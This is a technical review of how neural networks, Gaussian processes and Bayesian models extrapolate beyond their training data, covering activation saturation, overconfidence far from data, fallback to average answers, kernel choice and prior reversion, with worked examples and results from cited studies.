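The sigmoid activation function levels off at 0 and 1, and tanh levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the data, every unit in a network that uses them is close to one of these limits, so the network's output becomes constant. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves this for tanh networks of any depth, and proves that ReLU networks of any depth continue in straight lines. The proofs depend only on how the activation function behaves at very large inputs, so they extend to functions that behave like ReLU there, such as leaky ReLU and Swish.

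The constant can be far from the outcomes at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the largest outcome is 9. Its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because some units reached their limits only beyond that range. A tree would have predicted at most 9. Saturation also limits the flood forecasts of LSTMs, networks that process a time series step by step, as the section on record floods explains.

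Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies the sum s by the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, so its output is nearly s for large positive sums and nearly 0 for large negative ones. A single GELU unit therefore grows on one side and is flat on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a whole network normally diverges on both sides. Units with a positive weight grow to the right and units with a negative weight grow to the left, and a network needs both to fit a curve that rises in both directions.

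A GELU network with 64 units, trained on x², ended with positive weights on 34 units and negative weights on 30. Far from the data, its slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. The other network fitted the data comparatively badly. All its weights were positive, and its output levelled off on the left. The same reasoning applies to ReLU, whose units are also flat on one side, so the finding mainly shows that smoothing the kink does not remove the problem. Smoothing did help somewhat close to the data, where the GELU network followed the parabola between −6 and 6 better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

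A network can also extrapolate well if its activation function resembles the target. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could continue a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, but could not continue other functions. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of much higher degree.

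Periodic functions show how hard it is to get this match from the data alone. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with its Taylor polynomial of degree nine. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, so training data with moderate noise fits both about equally well. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the network receives sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, every new input falls on the same circle as the training inputs, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. This works only if the analyst already knows the period.

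The 2020 paper on periodic functions proposed learning the period instead, using an activation function called snake, x + sin²(ax), in which training can adjust a. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that networks with snake units consistently failed at periodic extrapolation, whether or not a was adjustable. In one test, a single snake unit was trained to match a snake curve with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs reached 1. The others settled at nearby values that fit better than the values around them but worse than 1.

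**Layer normalisation**, which is common in language models, can keep a network's output from growing without limit far from the data. It rescales the sums in a layer separately for each input so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a layer has two units whose sums are 3t and t when the input is at distance t from the origin. Their mean is 2t and their standard deviation is t, so the rescaled sums are 1 and −1 at every distance, and the growth doesn't reach later layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network within fixed limits, even far from the data, and that many networks without it can produce extremely large outputs. Experiments with networks of ordinary width agreed with both results.

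None of these theorems implies that errors must be large just beyond the training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that networks in scientific applications often predict well much further from that data than pessimistic guarantees suggest.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier outputs one score for each class. The **softmax** function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

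In a ReLU network, the two class scores far from the data change linearly with distance, and so does their difference. If the constant terms are small, a difference of 2 becomes 20 at ten times the distance, and the probability rises to 0.999999998. There are no training examples that far out, so this confidence comes only from extending the two lines.

Hein and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the predicted probability of one class approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. They assume that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region, which they expect to be true of any normally trained network.

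Adjusting the probabilities afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all scores by a constant. Dividing by 10 would reduce the difference of 20 to 2, but the difference would be 20 again at ten times the distance. Refusing to answer when confidence is low would not help either, because the confidence here is high.

To see how far out this happens, Hein and colleagues trained networks on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The table gives the median factor and the network's average confidence on its own test images, on other image collections and on smoothed noise.

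| Training images | Confidence on own test images | On other image collections | On smoothed noise | Factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49–82% | 46% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72–73% | 72% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 74–80% | 83% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53–59% | 61% | 9.9 |

When Hein and colleagues brought the multiplied noise back into the valid pixel range, the networks still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. Without this test, one could argue that the theorem is irrelevant to photographs, because multiplying an image by 8 gives pixel values that no real image can have.

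They also tried training the networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. The classification error barely changed. The factor for 99.9% confidence rose to about 45 for CIFAR-10 and to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The training could move the problem farther out but did not remove it, as the theorem implies for any ReLU network.

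Removing this extreme confidence requires changing the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that such confidence requires the gap between scores to grow without limit. Layer normalisation prevents this growth. Batch normalisation may not, because it rescales with averages from the training data and so does not adjust to the size of a distant input.

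Their own method adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the features in the last hidden layer, while the extra score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of those features. If the features grow tenfold, the ordinary scores grow about tenfold and the extra score about a hundredfold, so the extra class gets the highest score far from the data in almost every direction. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs closer to the data requires training on a separate collection of unfamiliar images. Bayesian methods, covered in the section on other models with priors, can also reduce the confidence of ReLU networks.

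### Falling back to an average answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images and texts became less familiar, networks' predictions often moved towards a cautious constant, the **optimal constant solution**. This is the single answer that minimises the training loss when the network ignores its input. The theorems so far would lead one to expect wild or overconfident predictions instead.

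The constant that a network falls back to depends on the loss. Under squared loss, it is the mean outcome, which is 6 for the five points. Under a Gaussian likelihood loss, the network predicts a mean and a spread, and the constant is a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 34.8. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes each get a probability of 10%.

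Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets with these three losses, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. For example, they trained on photographs and tested on sketches and paintings of the same objects, or trained on skin images from one country and tested on those from another. To measure how unfamiliar the test inputs were, they trained a second, simple model to tell them from the training inputs. Its average score was 0.5 if it could not distinguish them and 1 if it always could. The higher this score, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant. With the Gaussian loss the predicted spread also grew, so the outputs did not all simply shrink.

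One of the eight tests, on a set of Amazon reviews, is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less decisive on examples they get wrong, so this choice favours the hypothesis.

A straight line fitted to the five points illustrates the explanation they propose. Written as 6 + 4(x − 2), the line is the sum of a constant, which is the mean outcome, and a term that depends on the input. Without the second term, the prediction would always be 6. In a deep network, the weights of each layer respond mainly to the few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, which produce a value close to the optimal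 constant solution.

Kang and colleagues found that in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated the digits further or added more noise. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant. The signal weakened similarly in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalisation.

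Their theory supports the mechanism in the simplified case of two classes and ReLU networks with a bias only in the last layer. In deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer's trained weights respond almost only to a single direction, so inputs with little component along that direction produce small outputs. The last bias matches the optimal constant only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary contain the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

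Predictions do not always move towards the constant. On digits that an algorithm had altered to mislead the network (adversarial inputs), the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The alteration probably pushed the images towards directions the weights respond to. Kang and colleagues also tested a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when they blurred the pictures, but away from it when they added impulse noise (isolated extreme pixels). The network predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

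The fallback can be useful if the best constant answer is also safe. Kang and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier the option to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained the network to predict the reward of each option and then chose the one with the highest prediction. The ten classes are equally common, so always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, and the best constant answer is to abstain.

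As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, the network that predicted rewards abstained more often, although it had not been trained on noisy images. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. On the four data sets, the two methods earned similar rewards on familiar images, and reward prediction earned increasingly more as the images became less familiar. Its rewards came fairly close to those of a reference method that the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar images.

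This depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the training examples belonged to one class, always choosing that class would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, which is more than abstaining. The network would then fall back to the common class on unfamiliar inputs.

### When to expect which

The two sets of results concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues study inputs along a ray, which keep the same direction and grow without limit. The input x = 8 is on the same ray as the training input x = 4, but twice as far out. The weights already respond to this direction, so the signal grows and the network predicts 44 instead of 6. Kang and colleagues study inputs such as sketches, whose pixel values stay in the usual range but form unfamiliar patterns. Their theorem assumes that no input is longer than 1, and inputs along a ray soon exceed that length.

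Both effects appear in the networks that Hein and colleagues tested. Average confidence was always lower on other image collections and on smoothed noise than on the networks' own test images. It was still far above the 10% or 1% that the optimal constant solution would give, so the networks moved only partway towards the average answer. Multiplying noise images by a large enough factor raised confidence to 99.9%.

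Rocha and colleagues also think that both results are correct in their own settings. They attribute the fallback to normalisation, the large number of input dimensions, and softmax, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Softmax cannot be the main reason, because it also allows one class's probability to approach 1, as happens in ReLU classifiers when an input moves far along a ray. Normalisation isn't necessary either, since Kang and colleagues found the weakening signal without it. The remaining explanation is the number of dimensions, which gives an input many ways to be unfamiliar without being large.

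Layer normalisation creates a third case, in which the prediction levels off along a ray at a value that depends on the direction and need not be the average outcome. A model with a few numeric inputs and no normalisation is therefore likely to continue in a straight line. A model for images or text is more likely to drift towards the average, except on adversarial inputs. Rocha and colleagues point out that drifting towards the average can be the more dangerous error, because people are less likely to question a plausible value than one that is obviously too large.

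Language models show a similar fallback. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studies **fine-tuning**, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of the responses they want. Some of these examples ask about things the model does not know. The experiments changed only the training signal on these unfamiliar examples. As test questions became less familiar, models fine-tuned on sample answers moved towards the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples, not the average across all the fine-tuning data.

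When the developers fine-tune with rewards instead, the model falls back to the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. In the experiments, one reward function led to random guesses and another to abstentions. For example, on a quiz with four options per question, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a guess earns −0.5 points on average, so abstaining is better.

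## Gaussian processes return to their prior

A **Gaussian process** also returns to an average answer far from its data, but the analyst chooses that answer before seeing any examples. The choice is part of the **prior**, a probability distribution over the functions that might relate input to outcome. The training examples then rule out the functions that do not fit them, and the distribution over the remaining functions is the **posterior**. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression* (Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a bundle of random curves that all pass through the observed points. The prediction at a new input is the average of such curves, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

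The name comes from the assumption that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Such a prior needs only two ingredients. The mean function m(x) is the outcome expected at x before any data. The **kernel** k(x, x′) is the assumed covariance between the outcomes at two inputs, so it sets how similar they should be. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

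k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the prior standard deviation, and ℓ is the **length scale**, which determines how quickly the correlation between two outcomes falls with distance. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one unit, 0.14 at two and 0.0003 at four.

### The posterior mean and variance

The posterior has a closed form, which Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, write with a general prior mean:

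mean(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector k(x) contains the covariance between the new input and each training input, and the matrix K contains the covariances among the training inputs. The vector y − m contains each training outcome minus its prior mean. The number σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

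The mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the training outputs' deviations from their prior means. Examples that resemble the new input get more weight through k(x). The inverse matrix keeps two nearly identical examples from counting twice, and noise makes every example count for less. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount by which the examples reduce uncertainty at the new input. This variance covers only uncertainty about the function itself, so one adds σ² to predict a new noisy measurement, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes.

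Both corrections contain k(x). With the squared-exponential kernel, every entry of k(x) shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the data, so the corrections vanish and the prediction returns to the prior, which is called **prior reversion**. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes this happening both beyond the last observation and in sparsely sampled gaps between observations.

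Wang points out that the variance formula does not include the training outcomes y. With fixed settings, the outcomes 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 therefore give the same uncertainty at x = 8 as five identical readings would, and a trend accelerating away from the prior mean does not widen the interval.

### Reversion in the five-point example

Suppose the prior mean is 6 and the prior standard deviation is 5.9, the mean and standard deviation of the five outcomes, with a length scale of 1 and no noise. For simplicity, this calculation uses only the nearest example, x = 4, whose outcome of 16 is 10 above the prior mean. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes at x = 4 and at the new input, the prediction is 6 + 10ρ and the variance is (1 − ρ²) times the prior variance. At x = 5, one unit past the edge of the data, the prediction is 12.1 and the variance is 63% of the prior variance. At x = 6 they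 are 7.4 and 98%, and at x = 8 they are 6.0 and almost 100%.

The other four examples change this only near the edge. At x = 5, the weights on the examples, from x = 4 back to x = 0, are 0.95, −0.66, 0.40, −0.21 and 0.08. Multiplying them by the deviations 10, 3, −2, −5 and −6 and summing gives 7.3, so the prediction is 13.3, with 51% of the prior variance. At x = 6, the prediction is 7.7, with 97% of the prior variance.

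At x = 8 the full model predicts 6.0 with a standard deviation of 5.9, which is the optimal constant solution for a Gaussian likelihood loss. Neural networks only approached this kind of solution on unfamiliar images. The Gaussian process reaches it because the analyst based the prior on the mean and spread of the outcomes.

The 95% interval at x = 8 runs from about −5.6 to 17.6. It includes 16, the outcome if the curve levels off, but if the squares continue, the true value is 64, almost ten standard deviations above the mean. The interval widens with distance from the data, but only up to the width of the prior, so its accuracy there depends on the prior's assumption that outcomes vary around 6 with a standard deviation of about 5.9.

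### What the length scale changes

Analysts rarely know the length scale, so they usually choose the value with the highest **marginal likelihood**, the probability density that the prior gives to the observed outcomes. Doubling the length scale can far more than double the distance over which the prediction reverts, because all five examples affect the prediction. If only the nearest example counted, the distance would exactly double. The table gives the prediction at x = 8, plus or minus one standard deviation, for the squared-exponential kernel and for a rougher kernel from the Matérn family, s² · exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ). All six models pass exactly through the five points.

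| Length scale | Squared-exponential kernel | Matérn-1/2 kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 ± 5.9 | 6.2 ± 5.9 |
| 2 | 12.1 ± 5.6 | 7.4 ± 5.8 |
| 4 | 47.9 ± 1.4 | 9.7 ± 5.5 |

The squared-exponential kernel only allows extremely smooth functions. With a long length scale, the examples fix the slope, curvature and higher derivatives at the edge, and the model carries them all forward. As the length scale grows, the prediction approaches 64, the value of the polynomial through the points. At a length scale of 4, the prediction is already close to 48, but the standard deviation is so small that 64 is eleven standard deviations above it and 16 is twenty-two below. With the Matérn-1/2 kernel, only the last example influences predictions beyond the edge, and the interval stays wide.

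For the squared-exponential kernel, if the prior standard deviation stays at 5.9, the marginal likelihood is highest at 2 among these three length scales. With that standard deviation, a function with a length scale of 4 would rarely climb from 0 to 16 within four units. If the analyst also fits the prior standard deviation, the best of the three length scales is 4, with a prior standard deviation of about 24, and the prediction is 47.9 ± 5.8. Fitting the prior standard deviation therefore moves the prediction from 12 to 48, although it has no effect on the fit to the training data.

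Karvonen and Oates prove that this overconfidence is a general property of the squared-exponential kernel. If n noise-free examples lie anywhere in an interval of width w, the posterior variance throughout that interval is at most 2(√2·w/ℓ)²ⁿ/n! times the prior variance, where ℓ is the length scale. The factorial eventually outgrows the power, so the bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, wherever the examples lie. For the interval from 0 to 8 and a length scale of 1, the bound falls below 1 at 345 examples and then drops very quickly. With a thousand exact measurements between 0 and 4, the posterior variance at x = 8 would be almost zero. But the same measurements are compatible with a true value of either 64 or 16 at that point, so the model's confident prediction must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

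This happens because the kernel treats the unknown function as analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. In one illustration, all the examples lie in one corner of a square, covering a sixteenth of its area. The variance is still close to zero in a neighbouring region without data, whereas with two Matérn kernels it rises quickly with distance from the data.

Fitting the length scale does not stop the variance from falling in regions without data. A shorter length scale only slows the fall, and does so equally in regions with and without data. For Matérn kernels, Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance at an input cannot fall below a limit set by the input's distance to the nearest example, however many examples there are. They recommend a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 or 5/2 as the default, but popular packages such as scikit-learn still default to the squared-exponential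 kernel. Karvonen and Oates add that the squared-exponential kernel is far less dangerous with noisy data, although the variance still tends to zero as examples accumulate.

The length scale also affects predictions in gaps between examples. If the examples at x = 1, 2 and 3 are missing and the prior stays the same, the squared-exponential model with a length scale of 1 predicts 6.5 ± 5.8 at x = 2. This prediction has largely reverted to the prior, although there are examples on both sides. With a length scale of 2, the model predicts 8.1 ± 3.5, close to the straight line between the two neighbouring examples. The true square, 4, lies within the first interval but just below the second. Outcomes are less likely to stray far from the prior mean inside the observed range than outside it.

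### Kernels that continue a pattern

Some kernels do not decay with distance. A linear kernel, a + b·x·x′, describes straight lines with unknown intercept and slope, so the standard deviation of its predictions eventually grows in proportion to distance. A periodic kernel gives inputs a whole number of periods apart a correlation of 1. Adding two kernels describes the sum of two independent functions, such as a trend and a smooth deviation from it. Beyond the data, the predicted deviation shrinks toward zero, and the prediction returns to the trend instead of to a constant.

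The table shows such kernels applied to the five points. The squared-exponential part keeps a length scale of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 5.9, and the priors on the trends are so wide that the data determine the trends.

| Kernel | Prediction at x = 8 |
|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 6.0 ± 5.9 |
| Periodic, with a period of 5 | 9 ± 0 |
| Squared-exponential plus straight line | 30.9 ± 14.2 |
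| Squared-exponential plus quadratic | 64 ± 45 |

With the periodic kernel, x = 8 is a repeat of x = 3, so the prediction is 9 with no uncertainty. The quadratic trend predicts the correct value of 64 exactly, but its standard deviation of 45 also allows for a curve that levels off at 16. The interval reflects the range of functions the analyst permits, so permitting more of them widens it.

*Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) proposes measuring how well the data support a prediction by how much the data reduce the prior variance. On that measure, a prediction at x = 8 has almost no support under the squared-exponential kernel and complete support under the periodic one, so the score measures support only if the kernel is right.

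In *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, Wilson and Adams (2013) trained models with different kernels on 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them on the next 301 months. All the kernels gave practically the same predictions over the training period, so the fit to the training data did little to distinguish between them. Over the test period, the squared-exponential, Matérn and periodic kernels each had a mean squared error of about 1,200.

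The paper's own kernel, the **spectral mixture**, had an error of 9.5. It is a weighted sum of cosines, each multiplied by a squared-exponential curve, and training sets each component's period and how fast it fades. Correlations return after every period, so a pattern can continue for a long time before the prediction reverts to the prior mean. On airline passenger numbers, its error was 460, compared with 37,000 for the Matérn kernel, whose forecast moved quickly to the prior mean.

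Another experiment used a function with three identical ripple patterns, centred at −10, 0 and 10, and left the stretch from −4.5 to 4.5 out of the training data. The standard kernels predicted reasonably only within about half a unit of the data, while the spectral mixture kernel reconstructed the missing middle pattern almost perfectly. All the series tested had strong regular patterns, so the results show that a suitable kernel can extrapolate a repeating pattern, but not that the data alone can reveal whether the pattern will persist.

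### Gaussian processes where groups do not overlap

In medicine and the social sciences, extrapolation often arises when researchers compare a treated group with an untreated one. If everyone under 30 was treated, for example, the model must predict how they would have fared without treatment. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, tested Gaussian processes on this problem. They rescaled the outcomes to mean 0 and variance 1 and gave the prior the same mean and variance, corresponding to the 6 and 5.9 in the five-point example. They set the length scale from the inputs alone.

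Cho and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 500 people each. Each person had a single characteristic, which ranged from −3 to 1 in the treated group and from −2 to 3 in the untreated group. They drew the true relation between the characteristic and the outcome at random, as a sum of ten bell-shaped bumps, and set the treatment effect to 3 for everyone. They compared the Gaussian process with a linear model and with BART (Bayesian additive regression trees, described in the next section). Their main measure was coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true effect.

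Where the groups overlapped, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Outside the overlap, they widened and contained it more than 95% of the time. BART's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, so they contained the true value too often inside the overlap and too rarely outside it. The linear model's intervals contained it too rarely in both regions. The Gaussian process's error in estimating the average effect was 76% as large as the linear model's and 89% as large as BART's.

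Kernel regularised least squares fits practically the same curve as a Gaussian process, so the Gaussian process's wide intervals do not come from a better curve. The least squares method computes its interval as if the fitted curve were the only candidate. Every curve of this kind returns to the mean far from the data, so the interval narrows where the prediction has the least support.

The simulation's bell-shaped bumps favour the Gaussian process, however, because its kernel describes such functions and because they return to zero, as its predictions do. When the three researchers later drew quadratic functions instead, coverage outside the overlap held up at first on one side and then fell to roughly 75%. BART did much worse, with coverage below 50% on one side and 25% on the other. For extrapolating this far, they recommend a kernel that includes a trend.

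The choice of trend can change a study's result. Cho and colleagues examined handgun background checks in Vermont before and after June 2008, when the US Supreme Court struck down the handgun ban in Washington, D.C. They trained a Gaussian process on the seven years before the ruling and compared its forecast with what followed. When they added a yearly cycle and a linear trend to the squared-exponential kernel, many of the later values fell outside the forecast interval, as if the ruling had raised sales. When they used a quadratic trend instead of the linear one, the interval became so wide that the later values no longer stood out. The researchers describe the choice between the two trends as an assumption that comes from outside the data.

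### Stationarity as an assumption

A kernel is **stationary** if it depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The squared-exponential, Matérn, periodic and spectral mixture kernels are all stationary. With a constant prior mean, such a kernel implies that outcomes have the same average and the same spread at every input. For the five points, an outcome of 64 is therefore as unlikely at x = 800 as at x = 2. Few people who had seen the squares would accept that, so stationarity is indeed a strong assumption for quantities that grow. Karvonen and Oates, who confine their recommendations to stationary kernels, remark in a footnote that using one is probably not reasonable.

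The argument for stationarity is that the kernel has to be restricted somehow, because, as Wilson and Adams note, a single data set carries essentially no information about the covariances if any kernel is possible. Stationarity lets the model learn from pairs of examples in one place how pairs the same distance apart behave elsewhere. This is sensible for deviations around a stable level, such as the ripples above, and for short distances past the edge of the data. Farther out, returning to the prior is harmless if the prior mean is a safe default, and *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) carries this behaviour over to decision trees. But the width of the interval far from the data, such as at x = 8, is then an input chosen by the analyst, not a finding.

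The prior can also be learned from past series, such as the learning curves of previously trained models. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, estimate the prior mean and covariances this way. On the Mauna Loa data, their method had a 21% lower error than an expert-designed kernel. Their first way of extending the learned prior made the variance collapse at inputs far from those in the past series. They now learn only the differences from a standard kernel, so the model reverts to that kernel where the past series give no information.

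Suppose an analyst had many past series that all began 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, and that at x = 8 half of them reached 64 while the other half stayed at 16. The learned prior would have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 24 at x = 8, and the five new points would not change either number, because every past series shares them. The interval within one standard deviation of the mean includes both outcomes, but the normal distribution has its highest density at 40, a value that none of the past series had at x = 8.

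## Other models with priors: Bayesian neural networks, Bayesian trees and prior-fitted networks

A Gaussian process puts its prior directly on the outcome at every input, so the analyst knows in advance what the model will predict far from the data. Other Bayesian models put the prior on internal quantities, such as the weights of a neural network or the constants in a tree's cells. Their predictions at x = 8 depend on how those quantities affect the output there, and don't necessarily return to a conservative average.

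The ReLU network with kinks at 0, 1, 2 and 3 that passes through the five points becomes a Bayesian model if the kinks stay fixed and each of the four output weights gets a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The five exact points determine all four weights, so the posterior contains a single function, which predicts 44 at x = 8 with no uncertainty. Adding a fifth unit, max(0, x − 6), changes the prediction to 44 ± 4, because the unit's output is 0 at all five inputs and its weight therefore keeps its prior distribution. With a unit starting at every whole number from 4 upwards, the prediction is 44 ± 11 at x = 8 and 72 ± 29 at x = 12.

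The mean continues in a straight line, as in an ordinary ReLU network, and the interval keeps widening. The Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returned to 6.0 ± 5.9 instead. All the uncertainty in the ReLU model comes from units that start beyond the data, so the interval at x = 8 depends on how many of these units the analyst included.

### Bayesian neural networks

A **Bayesian neural network** has a prior over all its weights, usually an independent normal distribution with mean 0 for each. Its posterior over the weights w after seeing the data D is proportional to p(D | w) · p(w). The prediction is an average over that posterior:

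p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

No one can calculate this integral exactly for a real network, so researchers draw many sets of weights from an approximate posterior, run the network with each and average the outputs. Ordinary training keeps a single set of weights. With the usual penalty on large weights, this is approximately the set with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

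Bayesian averaging can make a neural network less accurate than a single trained network on data unlike the training data, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In principle, averaging should help there, because sets of weights that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere, and the average turns their disagreement into uncertainty. The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes a lot of computation but stays close to the exact posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the Bayesian version of a 20-layer network was over 5% more accurate than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

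Their Lemma 1 explains part of this failure. Some pixels in the corners of MNIST images are 0 in every training image, so the weights on them don't affect the likelihood of the training data. If the prior treats each of these weights as independent of all other weights, their posterior equals their prior. A network sampled from the posterior then has random weights on these pixels, which do no harm until a test image has noise in its corners. If 100 such pixels have brightness 0.5 and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, these pixels' contribution to the input of each first-layer unit has a standard deviation of 5.

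Random weights with mean 0 cancel out on average in models that are linear in their weights, such as the example above, where extra units never moved the mean from 44. In a network, the activation function prevents this. Suppose the other inputs bring a unit's sum to 0, and a pixel of brightness 1 adds a random weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's average output is then 0.4, compared with 0 without the pixel. The MAP estimate avoids the problem because the penalty pushes unused weights to 0, so the network ignores these pixels.

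The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data. If two sensors always gave the same reading, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and this random difference affects predictions when the sensors give different readings. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding noise to test images. The noise hurt the Bayesian network far more than the single network when added along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, but the two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

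The theory predicts that noise does the most damage, because it breaks such constant sums, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. The results broadly agree. On MNIST, the Bayesian networks were most competitive on rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared digits. On digits with added fog or brightness, a Bayesian convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Each member of the ensemble is close to a MAP estimate, so it has no random weights of this kind. A cruder approximation to the posterior can therefore do better under shift than an accurate one.

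Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior to match the training inputs. In the first layer, they set the prior variance of the weights along each direction proportional to the variance of the inputs in that direction, plus a small constant, so a pixel that never varied gets weights close to 0. This improved accuracy under most shifts for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with ensembles. It helped little with a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a second change to the prior. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than a single network. The sampling method limited the experiments to small networks.

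The repaired prior assumes that an input that never varied in training has almost no effect. This is reasonable for stray noise in the corner of an image. But if all the measurements in an experiment were taken at 20 °C, the model would predict nearly the same outcome at 30 °C, with almost no added uncertainty. The ordinary prior would give a wider interval at 30 °C, which is better if temperature affects the outcome.

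### Confidence far from the data

Bayesian averaging does reduce the confidence of ReLU classifiers far from the data, which approaches certainty in ordinary networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove this for two classes. Their approximation replaces the score m, the difference between the two class scores, with

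m / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the score over the posterior. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance. The standard deviation √v grows in proportion to distance too, so the ratio levels off.

Suppose the score is 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted score is 1.69, which gives a probability of 84%, compared with 88% without the adjustment. At ten times the distance, the score is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. The probability is then 95.9%, close to its limit of 96.1%, whereas the ordinary network would give 99.9999998%. If the standard deviation were four times as large, the limit would be 69%. How far confidence stays below 100% therefore depends on the spread of the weights.

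A distribution over the weights of the last layer is enough for this result. Kristiadi and colleagues used a **Laplace approximation**, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a spread calculated from the curvature of the loss there. The method requires no retraining and, with two classes, leaves every predicted class unchanged. They tested it on pairs of easily confused classes from four image collections, and on images of random noise multiplied by 100. The table gives average confidence, which cannot fall below 50% with two classes.

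| Training images | Ordinary network, test images | Ordinary network, noise | Bayesian last layer, test images | Bayesian last layer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

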